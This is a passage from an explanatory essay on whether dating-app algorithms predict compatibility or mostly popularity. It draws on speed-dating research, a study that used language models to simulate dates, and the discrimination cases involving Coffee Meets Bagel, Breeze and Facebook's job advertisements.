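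The researchers used these estimates to rank every candidate for every user, added random variation for tastes that the data didn't record, and ran the deferred acceptance procedure. They compared the predicted couples with pairs who had exchanged contact details or written phrases such as "let's meet". These later matches were a separate test because the researchers had estimated preferences only from first messages. The correlation between partners' ages was 0.70 in both groups. For income it was 0.10 in the predicted couples and 0.15 in the actual pairs, and for education it was 0.15 and 0.12. The predictions understated the similarity in looks, with a correlation of 0.16 compared with 0.31 in the actual pairs.

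They then reweighted the users to resemble the adult population of the two cities and compared the predictions with married couples. Finally, they removed the terms for differences between partners and repeated the prediction:

| Trait | Married couples | Predicted from all preferences | Predicted without the difference terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Education | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
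| Looks | 0.34 to 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Height | 0.31 to 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Income | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

The largest gap between prediction and reality is in education. Hitsch and colleagues suggest this is because people often meet partners at school or work, where others have a similar education, whereas in their model anyone can meet anyone. But the gap also depends on how one interprets choices that the recorded traits don't explain. If these choices were mistakes that people corrected before marrying, the simulation should exclude them, which raises the predicted correlation in education to 0.53.

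### Preferring similar partners

The last column of the table supports the objection that sorting may happen because people want partners like themselves, not because they compete for the same people. If Ben prefers Dana because they have a lot in common, a service that introduces them is giving him what he wants. But if he prefers Clara, the service has introduced him to Dana because Clara would probably turn him down.

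Hitsch and colleagues concluded that preferences for similarity produced most of the sorting in their model, including sorting by ethnicity. In the census data, 72% of married black men had a black wife. The model predicted 43%, but this fell to 9% when the researchers removed preferences about ethnicity, close to the 6% of women in the simulation who were black. Shared preferences for income, education or looks therefore couldn't account for most of the sorting by ethnicity.

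Users also differed considerably in who they wanted. If everyone had ranked the about 1,500 people on the other side in the same order, the average user would have been matched with someone 750 places below their first choice. In the stable matching that Hitsch and colleagues computed for users who had found a match on the site, the average gap was 36 places for men and 28 for women. Part of this variety comes from random variation in the model, which may include mistakes as well as real tastes.

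These results are weaker evidence about popularity than about individual traits. A rich, plain man and a poor, beautiful woman could be equally popular, so couples could match perfectly in popularity while differing widely in income and looks. The table would not show this because it gives correlations for one trait at a time. The researchers also deleted the difference terms without re-estimating the other preferences. The model had no term for similarity in looks, so the fall in the correlation in looks from 0.18 to 0.03 must have come indirectly through other traits.

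A preference for similar partners could have a biological origin. *Assortative Mating Is a Natural Consequence of Heritable Variation in Preferences* describes a simulation of 100 generations in which children inherited both traits and preferences. Over time, the simulated people came to prefer traits they had themselves. The Association for Psychological Science's *Like Likes Like* gives the example of a person who inherits tallness from one parent and a liking for tall partners from the other. The researchers call the simulation a toy model and make no claim about how much it explains in real life.

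Measured preferences sometimes explain very little of why partners are alike. *Do assortative preferences contribute to assortative mating for adiposity?* reports a study of 62 couples whose body mass indexes (weight relative to height) had a correlation of 0.49. The researchers also measured how much each partner liked signs of higher or lower weight in faces. Adjusting for these preferences left the correlation between 0.47 and 0.50. This counts against individual taste as the explanation for these couples' similar weight, but the sample was small and preferences about faces may not capture preferences about bodies.

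It is hard to tell from studies of married couples whether everyone prefers the same partners or each person prefers someone similar. *The mechanism of assortative mating for educational attainment* used about 3,000 pairs of twins and their spouses in Finland and the Netherlands to separate choice from social background. Of the correlation of 0.51 between Finnish spouses' education, the researchers attributed 0.35 to people choosing partners on education itself and 0.16 to similar backgrounds. Of the Dutch correlation of 0.45, they attributed 0.30 to choice and 0.15 to background. But people could be choosing on education because everyone wants a highly educated partner or because each person wants an equally educated one, and either would count as choice.

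Comparing the partners people say they want with the partners they have doesn't settle whether their preferences led to the match. Eastwick, Finkel and Simpson (2019) list at least six other explanations for a correlation between people's ideals and their partners' traits. Competition can create this correlation if good-looking people both ask for good-looking partners and have more success attracting them. Their partners will then match their stated ideals even if everyone would have chosen the same people.

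Hunt and colleagues found a strong correlation in attractiveness between partners who began dating within a month of meeting, and a much weaker one between partners who had known each other for a long time before dating, according to Northwestern University's *When attractive people do or don't choose equally good looking mates* (2015). Couples who had been friends first were also less closely matched. Competition for good-looking strangers would explain the difference if people discover more individual reasons to like someone as they get to know them. A fixed wish for an equally attractive partner wouldn't explain it by itself. Dating apps mostly introduce strangers, so they may create the conditions in which sorting by looks is strongest.

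In *Search Frictions, Sorting, and Matching in Two-Sided Markets*, Yoo, Yao and colleagues (2023) used an experiment on a dating platform to test whether expectations of rejection also contribute. Ordinary users had to like a profile to find out whether its owner had liked them, while randomly selected users could see this in advance. When the selected users matched with people who had liked them, the couples differed more in age, education, body type, race and popularity.

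Yoo and colleagues explain that users normally guess from similarity whether someone will accept them. Users who know that a dissimilar person is interested are more willing to start a conversation. Hitsch and colleagues found instead that fear of rejection made little difference, but they studied a different platform. Because the selection was random, the experiment is good evidence that information about likes can reduce sorting.

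Yoo and colleagues used a model of users' choices and Gale and Shapley's procedure to estimate how much sorting would remain if searching took no time or effort and people knew who would accept them. Removing these obstacles reduced sorting by about 40% for popularity, 21% for race, 12% for years of schooling and 9% for age. In their model, the remaining 60% of the sorting by popularity comes from users' preferences. That 60% includes both competition for the same popular people and any preference for a partner of similar popularity.

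## Can a model predict compatibility, or only popularity?

The four-person example assumed the software had the true chance of every like. Real software has to estimate those chances, and some parts of a person's interest are much easier to estimate than others. If a service can work out who is popular but not who suits whom, it will rank people in much the same order for everyone, even if each list looks personal.

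### Splitting interest into four parts

Suppose members of a dating service rate their interest in each other from 1 to 9. Person i's interest in person j is the sum of four parts:

interest of i in j = m + a_i + p_j + r_ij

Here m is the average of all ratings. a_i is how far the ratings i gives lie above or below that average, so it measures how readily i likes people. p_j is how far the ratings j receives lie above or below the average, which is j's popularity and what a desirability score is meant to estimate. The remainder, r_ij, is specific to the pair. Two people are compatible, in the everyday sense, if r_ij and r_ji are both high.

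Suppose Eric and Finn rate Grace and Holly, and the average rating is 5. Eric is hard to please (−1) and Finn is easy to please (+1). Grace is popular (+1) and Holly is less popular (−1). But Eric finds Holly funny and Finn doesn't, so the pair-specific part of the rating is +1.5 for Eric with Holly and for Finn with Grace, and −1.5 for the other two pairs.

| | Grace | Holly |
|---|---|---|
| Eric's real interest | 3.5 | 4.5 |
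| Finn's real interest | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Eric's interest, predicted without the pair-specific part | 5 | 3 |
| Finn's interest, predicted without the pair-specific part | 7 | 5 |

Eric prefers Holly. A model that has no information about the pair-specific part can do no better than guess its average, which is zero, and it then puts Grace first for both men. The same happens with any two candidates j and k:

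(m + a_i + p_j) − (m + a_i + p_k) = p_j − p_k

The right-hand side doesn't depend on i, because i's own readiness to like people adds the same amount to every candidate's score. The scores still differ between users, so the service could tell Finn that Grace is a 70% match and tell Eric that she is a 50% match, but it would rank the candidates in the same order for both. Turning interest into a probability doesn't change the order, as long as more interest means a higher probability. A filter for distance removes some people from a list and leaves the rest in the same order.

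### Adding the other person's readiness

A reciprocal recommender also estimates j's interest in i, which is m + a_j + p_i without the pair-specific part. If the service adds the two estimates, it ranks candidates by p_j + a_j. Everyone still gets the same order, but a person who likes almost everybody can now outrank someone who is more popular but choosier.

Multiplying chances can make the lists differ. Suppose the average chance of a like is 40%. Grace's chance of being liked is 20 percentage points above average, and her chance of liking someone is 20 points below. Holly is the reverse. Eric's chance of being liked is 15 points above average and Finn's is 15 points below, and this time both men are equally easy to please. The chances of a mutual like are:

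Eric with Grace: 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.21

Eric with Holly: 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15

Finn with Grace: 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03

Finn with Holly: 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.09

Eric now sees Grace first and Finn sees Holly first, although the model knows nothing about who suits whom. It has only two general numbers for each person, and any two users with the same two numbers would get the same list. (If Grace's choosiness cut every man's chance by the same proportion, instead of by the same number of points, Eric and Finn would get the same order again.)

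### Two speed-dating studies

Matching people by compatibility therefore depends on whether a model can predict the pair-specific part. Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017) tested this in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* with two groups of students, 163 who went to speed-dating events in 2005 and 187 in 2007. One to two weeks beforehand, the students filled in a half-hour questionnaire about their personality and values, how warm and attractive they thought they were, and what they wanted in a partner, which gave 182 measures for the 2005 group and 112 for the 2007 group. Each student then had four-minute dates with about 12 people of the opposite sex. After each date, they rated how much they liked the person, how sexually attracted they were, and how likely they were to say yes.

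Differences in how readily students liked their dates accounted for 12% to 14% of the variation in these ratings, and differences in popularity for 23% to 26%. Pair-specific preferences accounted for 31% to 36%, the largest share of the three, and the rest was measurement error. Students therefore differed in whom they wanted, which left plenty of variation for a good model to predict.

The researchers used random forests. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, such as whether a woman is outgoing and then whether the man says he wants an outgoing partner, and makes one prediction for each resulting group. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, 5,000 in this study, each grown from a random selection of the cases and questions. The cases left out of a tree show how well it predicts new ones. Because the trees can combine any trait of one person with any trait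 of the other, they can find combinations that no psychologist has thought of.

| What the model predicted | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| How readily a student liked others | 4% to 18% |
| How much others liked a student | 7% to 27% |
| Men's interest in particular women | −4.6% to −0.2% |
| Women's interest in particular men | −2.7% to 1.3% |

The explained share is 1 minus the ratio of the model's average squared error to the variance. A model that predicts the average for every pair has an error equal to the variance, so it explains 0%. A negative figure means the model did worse than predicting the average, which happens when it picks up chance patterns in some couples that don't hold for others. In the worst case above, the error was 1.90 and the variance was about 1.817, so the explained share was about −4.6% (1 − 1.90/1.817).

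In a stricter test, the researchers trained models on the 2005 group and used them to predict the 2007 group. Predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.19 for liking others and 0.26 for being liked. Squaring these gives 4% and 7%, the low ends of the ranges in the table. For interest in a particular person, the correlations were −0.06 for men and 0.02 for women. So the questionnaires contained some information about popularity, mostly in students' ratings of their own looks and value as a partner, but none that the models could use to predict who would want whom.

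Joel and colleagues checked whether random forests are simply bad at this kind of problem. The method found combinations of traits that the researchers had put in simulated data. It also explained 16% to 29% of pair-specific interest when it could use what students reported after the date, above all whether they had felt chemistry. That shows the pair-specific part isn't just noise. These reports are little help to a matchmaker, though, since feeling chemistry with someone is close to desiring them and nobody can report it before they meet.

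Nearly all the participants were university students of the same age, and Joel and colleagues expected that a more varied group might show matching by age, class or religion. They also noted that compatibility could consist of many tiny effects, which would take many thousands of participants to detect.

### Following interest for seven months

Four minutes may be too short for compatibility to show. Eastwick, Joel and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting romantic interest during early relationship development*, followed 208 single first-year students from October to April. Every three weeks, the students named the two people they most wanted a relationship with and kept rating everyone they had named before. They gave 7,179 reports on 1,065 potential partners. The researchers published their plan before running the analysis, so they couldn't pick whichever method gave the best result.

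Students' impressions of a potential partner, such as how attractive or dependable the person seemed, explained about 36% of their initial interest. The researchers then added 159 measures of the students' own traits, which should have raised that share a good deal if certain kinds of people fall for certain kinds of partner. It rose by 2.9 percentage points on average, and none of 16 statistical tests showed a significant improvement. Students also weren't especially interested in people who matched the ideals they had stated at the start.

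The potential partners didn't fill in questionnaires, so the study couldn't compare both people's answers, as a dating service would. The students also chose whom to report on, which left out most of the people who would never have suited them.

Popularity seems to matter less as people get to know each other. Eastwick and Joel's 2025 review, *How Do People Feel About Mates?*, attributes 25% of the variation in feelings to popularity at first attraction, but 6% among people who have known each other for weeks or months. Independent ratings of a person's looks correlated at 0.37 with others' interest at first meetings, but at only 0.03 in the seven-month study. A ranking learned from likes is therefore best at predicting first impressions. Eastwick and Joel, who carried out much of this research themselves, think that couples largely create their compatibility through shared experiences. If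 so, much of it doesn't exist yet when a service chooses whom to introduce.

Research on established couples doesn't support matching services' promises of lasting relationships either. Joel, Eastwick and colleagues combined 43 datasets on couples in *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality*. Once they knew how one partner saw the relationship, the other partner's answers added nothing to the prediction, and they could hardly predict whether a relationship would get better or worse. But these people had already chosen each other, so we can learn little from the data about pairs who would never have become couples.

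### The case for describing what you want

The blogger Scott Alexander defends dating profiles that state what a person is like and what they want. In *Highlights From The Comments On Dating Preferences*, he asks why anyone would go on three dates before learning that the other person hates children, when both could have said so in advance. He also points out that people mostly agree about looks, so they compete for the same few partners, but if atheists want atheists and Christians want Christians, everyone can have what they want. Religion and the wish for children belong to the pair-specific part, and a service can learn each with one question.

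This seems right, and the speed-dating results don't contradict it, because students in a group are already similar in age and education. Hitsch and colleagues studied a much more varied group of dating-site users and found strong pair-specific preferences about age, education and ethnicity.

Alexander cited a figure that only 4% of American marriages are between a Democrat and a Republican, which supports his argument more strongly than he now thinks. If 30% of people belong to each party, random pairing would produce 2 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 18%, because either spouse can be the Democrat, as some readers noted. Marriages across party lines are thus less than a quarter as common as chance would make them. Alexander had accepted another reader's calculation of 9%, which left out the doubling, and conceded that the real figure was only a little below chance. Some of the difference between 4% and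 18% must come from where people live and whom they meet, so it doesn't measure preference alone.

Alexander's other main example is OkCupid, which used to ask users questions such as whether they liked big parties, and how they would want a partner to answer. It then calculated a match percentage for every pair. For a while, his highest match in the United States was his girlfriend, whom he had met elsewhere. That is impressive, but it is only one couple, and the interests and friends that had brought them together may also have shaped their answers.

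Popularity can also account for much of a match percentage. Nearly everyone wants a kind and intelligent partner, so a kind and intelligent candidate scores well with nearly everyone. Subtracting the average from each ideal and each trait corrects for this, leaving only the ways in which a user's wishes are unusual. Eastwick and Joel describe a study of more than 10,000 people in 43 countries that did this for 35 traits. After the correction, the match between people's ideals and a partner's traits had a correlation of 0.19 with how they felt about the partner, which means it accounted for less than 4% of the variation in those feelings. Without the correction, the effect looked at least twice as large.

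Vague questions may be part of the problem. One of Alexander's readers asked people what they meant by the qualities they wanted, and found that a man who wanted a "nice" partner meant someone who would take the role of a housewife. Another man might mean something different by the same word, yet both would get the same score on a questionnaire. The study was quick and informal, but it suggests that more specific questions could pick up preferences that the standard ones miss.

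Alexander had also invented five very different dating profiles to show how much people's tastes vary. The most popular comment among his readers was some version of being in love with Hana, the woman he admitted writing to resemble people in his own circle. Attraction to Hana may well vary from person to person across the whole population, but his readers largely shared it, so software ranking the five women for them could have put her first every time.

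### What behaviour might reveal

A dating service records what people do, and those records may contain information about specific pairs that isn't in their questionnaire answers about themselves. For example, if people who liked the same unusual profiles as Eric also like Holly, collaborative filtering can predict that Eric will like her more than her popularity suggests.

The argument is sound, but common measures of success don't test it. Xia and colleagues, for example, judged collaborative filtering by whether it found people who had replied to a user's messages. Popular people receive many messages, so a method can do well on such a test partly by recommending them. A model has to beat a list that ranks everyone by popularity and readiness to reply before we can conclude that it predicts compatibility.

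The after-date reports in the speed-dating studies suggest that better data might help. A service that asks how each date went could learn which people a user felt chemistry with, and look for others like them. But the 16% to 29% came from students' reports on the same person whose appeal the model was predicting. Using such reports to predict how a user will feel about someone they haven't met is harder, and the studies didn't attempt it.

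### Language models as matchmakers

A language model can read a whole profile instead of a list of scores, and it can simulate a conversation between two people who have never met. In *Love First, Know Later*, Shang, Yan and Liu (2025) tried this on records of 8,378 four-minute speed dates from 2002 to 2004. One model turned each person's questionnaire into a short character description. A second played both people on a simulated date, and an observer model read the conversation and rated the pair from 0 to 10. The aim was to predict whether both people had said yes to each other in real life.

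| Method, using only what was known before the date | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated date, rated by an observer | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Logistic regression (a standard statistical method) | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Similarity of the two people's answers | 0.55 | 0.54 |

AUC is the chance that the method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair who matched than to a randomly chosen pair who didn't, so a coin toss would get 0.50. The simulated dates were no better than the old statistical method. They may also have the same problem, since a description written from a questionnaire can't contain much that the questionnaire didn't. The observer was also instructed to consider shared interests and values, although earlier speed-dating research cited by Joel, Eastwick and Finkel found that similarity had almost nothing to do with initial attraction.

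A model could reach an AUC of 0.60 without predicting compatibility. Two popular people who like almost everyone are more likely to match than two unpopular, choosy ones, so a model could do better than chance by estimating only how popular and how choosy each person is. Shang and colleagues didn't separate these effects from compatibility. They proved that their matches would approach the ideal ones as the simulated people behaved more like the real ones, but not that a profile contains enough information to simulate someone that closely.

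They also tested the method on 170 couples, some married and some divorced, who had answered 54 questions about their relationship. It did well, with an AUC of 0.92, though logistic regression reached 1.00. But the questions were about things like how the couple handled conflict, so a matching service couldn't use them for two people who haven't met.

### How much of the list is popularity?

The speed-dating figures allow a rough estimate. Popularity accounted for about 24% of the variation in interest and the pair-specific part for about 34%. Suppose a service knows everyone's popularity exactly. This is not far from reality, because ratings from only a dozen dates measured a student's popularity with a reliability of 0.86 to 0.88, where 1 would mean no measurement error. If the service can also predict a share s of the pair-specific variation, popularity makes up this much of the variation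 in scores within one user's list:

24 / (24 + 34s)

The square root of this number is the correlation between the user's scores and a ranking by popularity alone.

| Share of the pair-specific part that the model predicts | Share of the list that is popularity | Correlation with the popularity ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 88% | 0.94 |
| 25% | 74% | 0.86 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.71 |

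Eastwick and Joel conclude that all combinations of the two people's traits together probably explain 3% or less of the variation in people's feelings, which roughly matches the second row. The third row is close to what the models achieved with reports made after the date. For compatibility to count as much as popularity, a model would have to predict 70% of the pair-specific part, far more than any model in these studies did.

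These numbers describe interest after a first meeting among students who were already much alike. In a whole city, differences in age, religion and plans for children make the pair-specific part larger, and a service can predict much of that by asking users about them. A list that uses these answers does reflect real compatibility, because it keeps apart people who would never have suited each other. The order of the remaining candidates probably depends much more on popularity than on fit. If the service ranks them by the probability of a mutual like, it also tends to show people others of similar popularity, and it may present the pairing to both people as a sign of compatibility.

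## Have real services sorted people by a trait they were never told to use?

Worked examples can show how software could sort people by ethnicity or wealth without a rule that mentions either, but not whether any company's software has done so. Outsiders can rarely check. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) point out in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* that most dating apps reveal little about their algorithms and that scientists have published little about them. Some evidence comes from users' complaints about the dating app Coffee Meets Bagel, the dating app Breeze's suspicions about its own software, and an experiment in which campaigners placed job advertisements on Facebook.

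### "No preference" on Coffee Meets Bagel

Coffee Meets Bagel sent each member one suggested partner a day. Members could enter their own ethnicity and the ethnicities they wanted to date, or choose "no preference". In 2016 BuzzFeed News described an Arab woman who had chosen "no preference" and noticed that all the men the app sent her appeared to be Arab or Muslim, judging by their names and photographs.

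She complained to customer service. They replied that the system took "no preference" to mean that she didn't care about ethnicity, not that she wanted variety, so it sent her men who strongly preferred women of her ethnicity. They added that, in the company's data, people who claimed to have no preference still tended to prefer their own group.

Dawoon Kang, one of the app's founders, gave BuzzFeed News a similar explanation. She said the software used data from other members to "maximize your connection rate" until it had enough data on a member's own choices to use those instead. She didn't define this rate, but it is presumably the share of suggestions that both people accept.

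Even a slight tendency could explain a lopsided set of suggestions. Suppose that members with no stated preference connect with 12% of the people the app suggests from their own ethnic group and 10% of those from other groups. If the software has no other information about a new member, it gets the most connections by suggesting only people from that member's own group. In practice, age, distance and mutual friends would also affect the choice, so the pattern would be less complete. The default could also be right on average but wrong for the woman who complained. GCN's *How Dating Apps Reinforce Racial Discrimination* quotes the Cornell researcher Jessie Taft, who objected that an algorithm that repeats "good" past matches can narrow the choices of people who have no ethnic preference.

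An app can produce a similar pattern without predicting what a woman wants, by following other members' stated preferences. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women use the app, 50 of each are Arab, and every day the app gives each man one woman and each woman one man. All the women choose "no preference", but 30 of the Arab men ask to see only Arab women. The app has to send those 30 men to 30 of the 50 Arab women. If it pairs everyone else at random, the other 20 Arab women will rarely get an Arab man, because only 20 of the remaining 970 men are Arab. On an average day, about 61% of the Arab women would get an Arab man, compared with 5% if the app paired everyone at random. Requests like these make less difference to a large group, whose members would mostly see each other anyway.

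BuzzFeed News also heard of white women with no preference who saw mostly Asian men. A default that favours a member's own group can't explain this, but other members' requests might. At one point 55% of the app's members were white and 29% were Asian, and every white woman who asked for a single ethnicity asked for white men. If there were 100 men and 100 women in those proportions, and 40 of the 55 white women asked only for white men, they would be matched with 40 of the 55 white men. Of the 60 men left for everyone else, 29 would be Asian, so a woman with no preference would get an Asian man 48% of the time instead of 29%. BuzzFeed News didn't report how many women made such requests, so this is only a possible explanation.

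The evidence that the suggestions were lopsided is weak. Most of it comes from a journalist's friends and colleagues. Amanda Chicago Lewis wrote in LA Weekly that after almost three months on the app, she was getting only Asian men. Nobody counted the suggestions and compared them with the people available, and members who get an odd run of suggestions are more likely than others to talk about it.

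The evidence about the cause is better here, because the company itself described the default. But Coffee Meets Bagel had its members' ethnicities and deliberately used them in place of a missing preference, so its software didn't have to infer ethnicity from other data. Members were surprised that ethnicity could decide whom they saw after they had said it didn't matter to them.

### Why Breeze suspected its own algorithm

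Breeze, a dating app founded in 2020 by graduates of Delft University of Technology, had about 30,000 active users a month at the time of its case. It shows each user a handful of profiles a day. Two people who like each other arrange a date at a bar or restaurant without chatting first, and Breeze charges them for the match. Breeze's users depend more on the algorithm because they can't keep rejecting suggestions until better ones appear, as users can on many other apps.

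According to de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, Breeze's algorithm in 2023 used profile texts and people's likes to estimate a match percentage for each pair. Breeze didn't ask users about their ethnicity, and the algorithm had no access to their photographs.

Breeze now says its goal is "to maximise the number of dates and thus matches". Its current system uses, among other things, where people live, the languages they speak, a numerical summary of what they write, and who has liked them. Any of these could correlate with ethnic origin, just as tastes correlate with income. The 2023 system may have used different inputs.

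Some Breeze users said in a survey that they weren't seeing enough ethnic diversity, so the company examined its app. It concluded that the app was probably less likely to show dark-skinned users than light-skinned ones. The survey answers are weak evidence by themselves, because most of Breeze's users were light-skinned. If 10% of users had dark skin and the app picked five profiles a day at random, a user would see no dark-skinned person on 59% of days.

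Breeze's explanation relied on two assumptions: that people often prefer partners of their own ethnicity, and that the algorithm favours profiles with a high match percentage. Some invented numbers show how these could put a minority at a disadvantage. Suppose 90% of users are light-skinned, and everyone likes 12% of the profiles from their own group and 8% of those from the other. The average share of viewers who like a profile is then:

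light-skinned person's profile: 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 8% = 11.6%

dark-skinned person's profile: 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 8% = 8.4%

Both groups favour their own to the same degree, but most of the people who see a dark-skinned user's profile are light-skinned. If the groups were the same size, both figures would be 10%. In a mostly light-skinned population, a desirability score would therefore contain information about skin colour, even though the service never recorded it.

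An app could completely separate dark-skinned and light-skinned users without showing dark-skinned users less often. Suppose 10% of users have dark skin, and the algorithm learns everyone's tastes so well that each group sees only its own members. If everyone receives the same number of profiles, dark-skinned users will receive 10% of all the profiles shown, all of them belonging to dark-skinned people. The average dark-skinned user will then appear exactly as often as the average light-skinned user.

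The algorithm can only show dark-skinned users less often overall if it ranks people partly by general popularity. Breeze's current system does this at least for new members, who mostly see profiles that other users generally like. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius also think it plausible that the algorithm recommended popular people more often than their popularity warranted (popularity bias), because Breeze didn't mention any measures against this.

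They cite research on online dating in the United States and Europe that supports the assumption that people tend to prefer their own ethnicity. In the European study, dark-skinned people were also more likely to say they preferred light-skinned partners than partners from other groups outside their own, which would give light-skinned users a further advantage. But these studies measured preferences on other services, not what Breeze's algorithm did with the preferences of its own users.

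### Decision 2023-82

Breeze took its suspicion to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a state-funded body that assesses possible discrimination. The company asked whether the law allowed it to change the algorithm to promote diversity, and even to raise dark-skinned users' chances of a match. It worried that such measures might themselves count as unlawful favouritism.

The Institute answered on 6 September 2023 in decision 2023-82. It said people may prefer any ethnicity when choosing a date. But the Dutch Equal Treatment Act forbids companies to discriminate when they provide a service, and the Institute reasoned that an app that works sufficiently worse for dark-skinned users gives them less access to that service.

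Under Dutch law, direct discrimination means treating people differently because of a trait such as ethnicity. Indirect discrimination means using an apparently neutral practice that particularly affects people with that trait. Neither requires intent. The Institute ruled out direct discrimination because Breeze's algorithm had no data that directly indicated ethnicity. But it found indirect discrimination because it concluded that the algorithm showed dark-skinned people's profiles less often.

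Breeze hadn't tried to justify this effect, so the Institute said the company was both allowed and required to prevent it. According to the translation in Global Dating Insights' *Breeze Looks to Fix its Discriminatory AI*, correcting it wouldn't be favouritism, because the app would then introduce dark-skinned users only as often as everyone else. The Institute's decisions are advisory, so this one didn't have the force of a court order.

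The decision is much weaker as evidence of what the algorithm did. The Institute accepted Breeze's assumptions without citing supporting research, and it published no figure for how much less often dark-skinned users appeared. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius say that only a statistical analysis could establish that the app had disadvantaged these users.

They also think the algorithm might have been lawful even if it had. Indirect discrimination is allowed when it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Breeze could have argued that arranging dates is a legitimate aim, that its algorithm produces more matches than random suggestions would, and that no workable alternative would do the same with less harm. The Institute didn't examine these arguments, because it considered them irrelevant to the questions Breeze had asked.

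Later accounts sometimes made the case sound more certain than it was. Global Dating Insights wrote that Breeze had "realised" its algorithm was putting people with darker skin at a disadvantage, but the Breeze researcher it quoted, Thomas Crul, had written "we suspect". A year after the decision, in the announcement of a conference talk, *Algorithmic bias is everywhere (especially at Breeze)*, Crul (2024) still wrote only that the system "may be" discriminatory. He said that Breeze had been trying to audit it without breaking privacy law, but he reported no result. Breeze could not test its suspicion directly because it had never collected data on ethnicity.

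### Who saw Facebook's job advertisements

The software that delivers Facebook's job advertisements also decides who sees what by predicting how people will react, although it doesn't pair people with each other or need two people to say yes. A Facebook spokesperson quoted by the campaign group Global Witness said the system tries to show people the ads "they will be most interested in". It learns from what users click on, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, and Facebook's owner, Meta, acknowledged that a user's gender can be one of the inputs.

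Global Witness tested Facebook's ad system by placing advertisements for real jobs. In an early test, it asked Facebook to show them to adults in the UK and specified no gender. According to HRreview's *Facebook accused of perpetuating recruitment bias through targeted job adverts*, the lead investigator said this left it "entirely up to Facebook's algorithm" who saw them.

The group later placed job advertisements in France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India, South Africa and the UK, and used the results in complaints to the French and Dutch authorities in 2023. The French and Dutch advertisements ran for two-day periods between February and April, according to a CNN report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The think tank Ekklesia published the figures for the six countries together and for the Netherlands:

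| Test | Job | Who saw the advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| UK, early test | Mechanic | 96% men |
| UK, early test | Airline pilot | 75% men |
| Six countries together | Mechanic | 90.9% men |
| Six countries together | Preschool teacher | 78.6% women |
| Netherlands | Receptionist | 97% women |
| Netherlands | Chef | 79% men |

These percentages also depend on how many men and women use Facebook and on how much other advertisers will pay to reach them, but those factors alone can't easily explain the results. In the Netherlands, women made up 97% of the audience for the receptionist job and about 21% for the chef job. A shortage of men on Facebook would have raised women's share of both audiences.

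The experiment measured only who saw the advertisements. The software may have used gender directly to choose those people, or used other behaviour that differs between men and women. Across the six countries, ten men saw the mechanic job for every woman who did, but men weren't necessarily ten times as likely to click on it. Software that shows an advertisement to the people most likely to respond can turn a small difference in interest into a large difference in audience, just as a small difference in connection rates could decide every bagel.

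### Decision 2025-17 and Meta's response

Global Witness brought the Dutch case with Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation. On 18 February 2025, in decision 2025-17, the Institute found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by gender when it showed job advertisements to Dutch users. According to the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, the experiment created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to disprove. The Institute also held that Meta had a duty to check its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract it.

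A company or institution can overturn such a presumption with evidence. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe another case, decided a month after Breeze's, in which a student said her university's exam software had trouble recognising her face because of her dark skin. The university showed that the software had not disadvantaged her compared with light-skinned students, and the Institute found no discrimination in its use.

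HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* reported that the Institute had "ordered" Meta to change the algorithm, but this decision was advisory too. Dotto (2025), in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, quoted a 2023 statement by Meta: "We do not allow advertisers to target these ads based on gender." This doesn't answer the complaint, because if advertisers couldn't choose between men and women, the difference more probably arose when Meta's own software picked the audience.

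In an earlier, similar case, the US Justice Department sued Facebook over discrimination in housing advertisements. MediaLaws reports that the company settled by agreeing to develop a new system to address discrimination in how its algorithm delivered those ads.

France's human rights watchdog, the Defender of Rights, reached the same conclusion as the Dutch Institute on 10 October 2025. Global Witness brought the case with two French women's organisations, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. The watchdog recommended that Meta make its job advertisements non-discriminatory and gave it three months to report on its measures. Meta rejected the ruling in November. "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," a spokesperson said (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's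 ruling against algorithm*, 2025, copy on LexisNexis).

### How the cases compare

| | Coffee Meets Bagel | Breeze | Facebook job advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Connections | Matches that lead to dates | Users' interest in the advertisements |
| Data on the trait | Members' ethnicities and stated preferences | No ethnicity field or photographs, only indirect clues | Gender can be an input |
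| Pattern | Some members with no preference saw mainly their own ethnicity | Dark-skinned users probably appeared less often | Audiences followed gender stereotypes |
| How anyone knows | The company described a default it had chosen, and users gave anecdotes | The company inferred it, and the Institute accepted the inference | Campaigners measured it from outside |

Breeze is the only one of these services whose software had no direct data on the trait, but nobody has published a measurement of how often it showed dark-skinned users. Facebook's results make Breeze's suspicion more believable because they show that software can divide people along social lines when the customer hasn't asked for it. But Facebook's system may have used gender, so its results don't show that software can do this without data on the trait.

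The Institute's two legal findings of indirect discrimination don't settle this either, because one relied on the company's own reasoning and the other on an experiment. No one in these cases measured which users became couples. A dating app could show people a narrow range of profiles and still have little effect on who ends up together, if its users would have chosen the same kind of partner from a wider range.

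## Do dating services sort people by popularity or income in practice?

A dating service can sort its members by popularity only if they largely agree on who is desirable. Bruch and Newman (2018), in *Aspirational pursuit of mates in online dating markets*, looked for such agreement in the messages that heterosexual members of a free American dating site sent in January 2014. They studied New York, Boston, Chicago and Seattle separately, so that distance would matter little.

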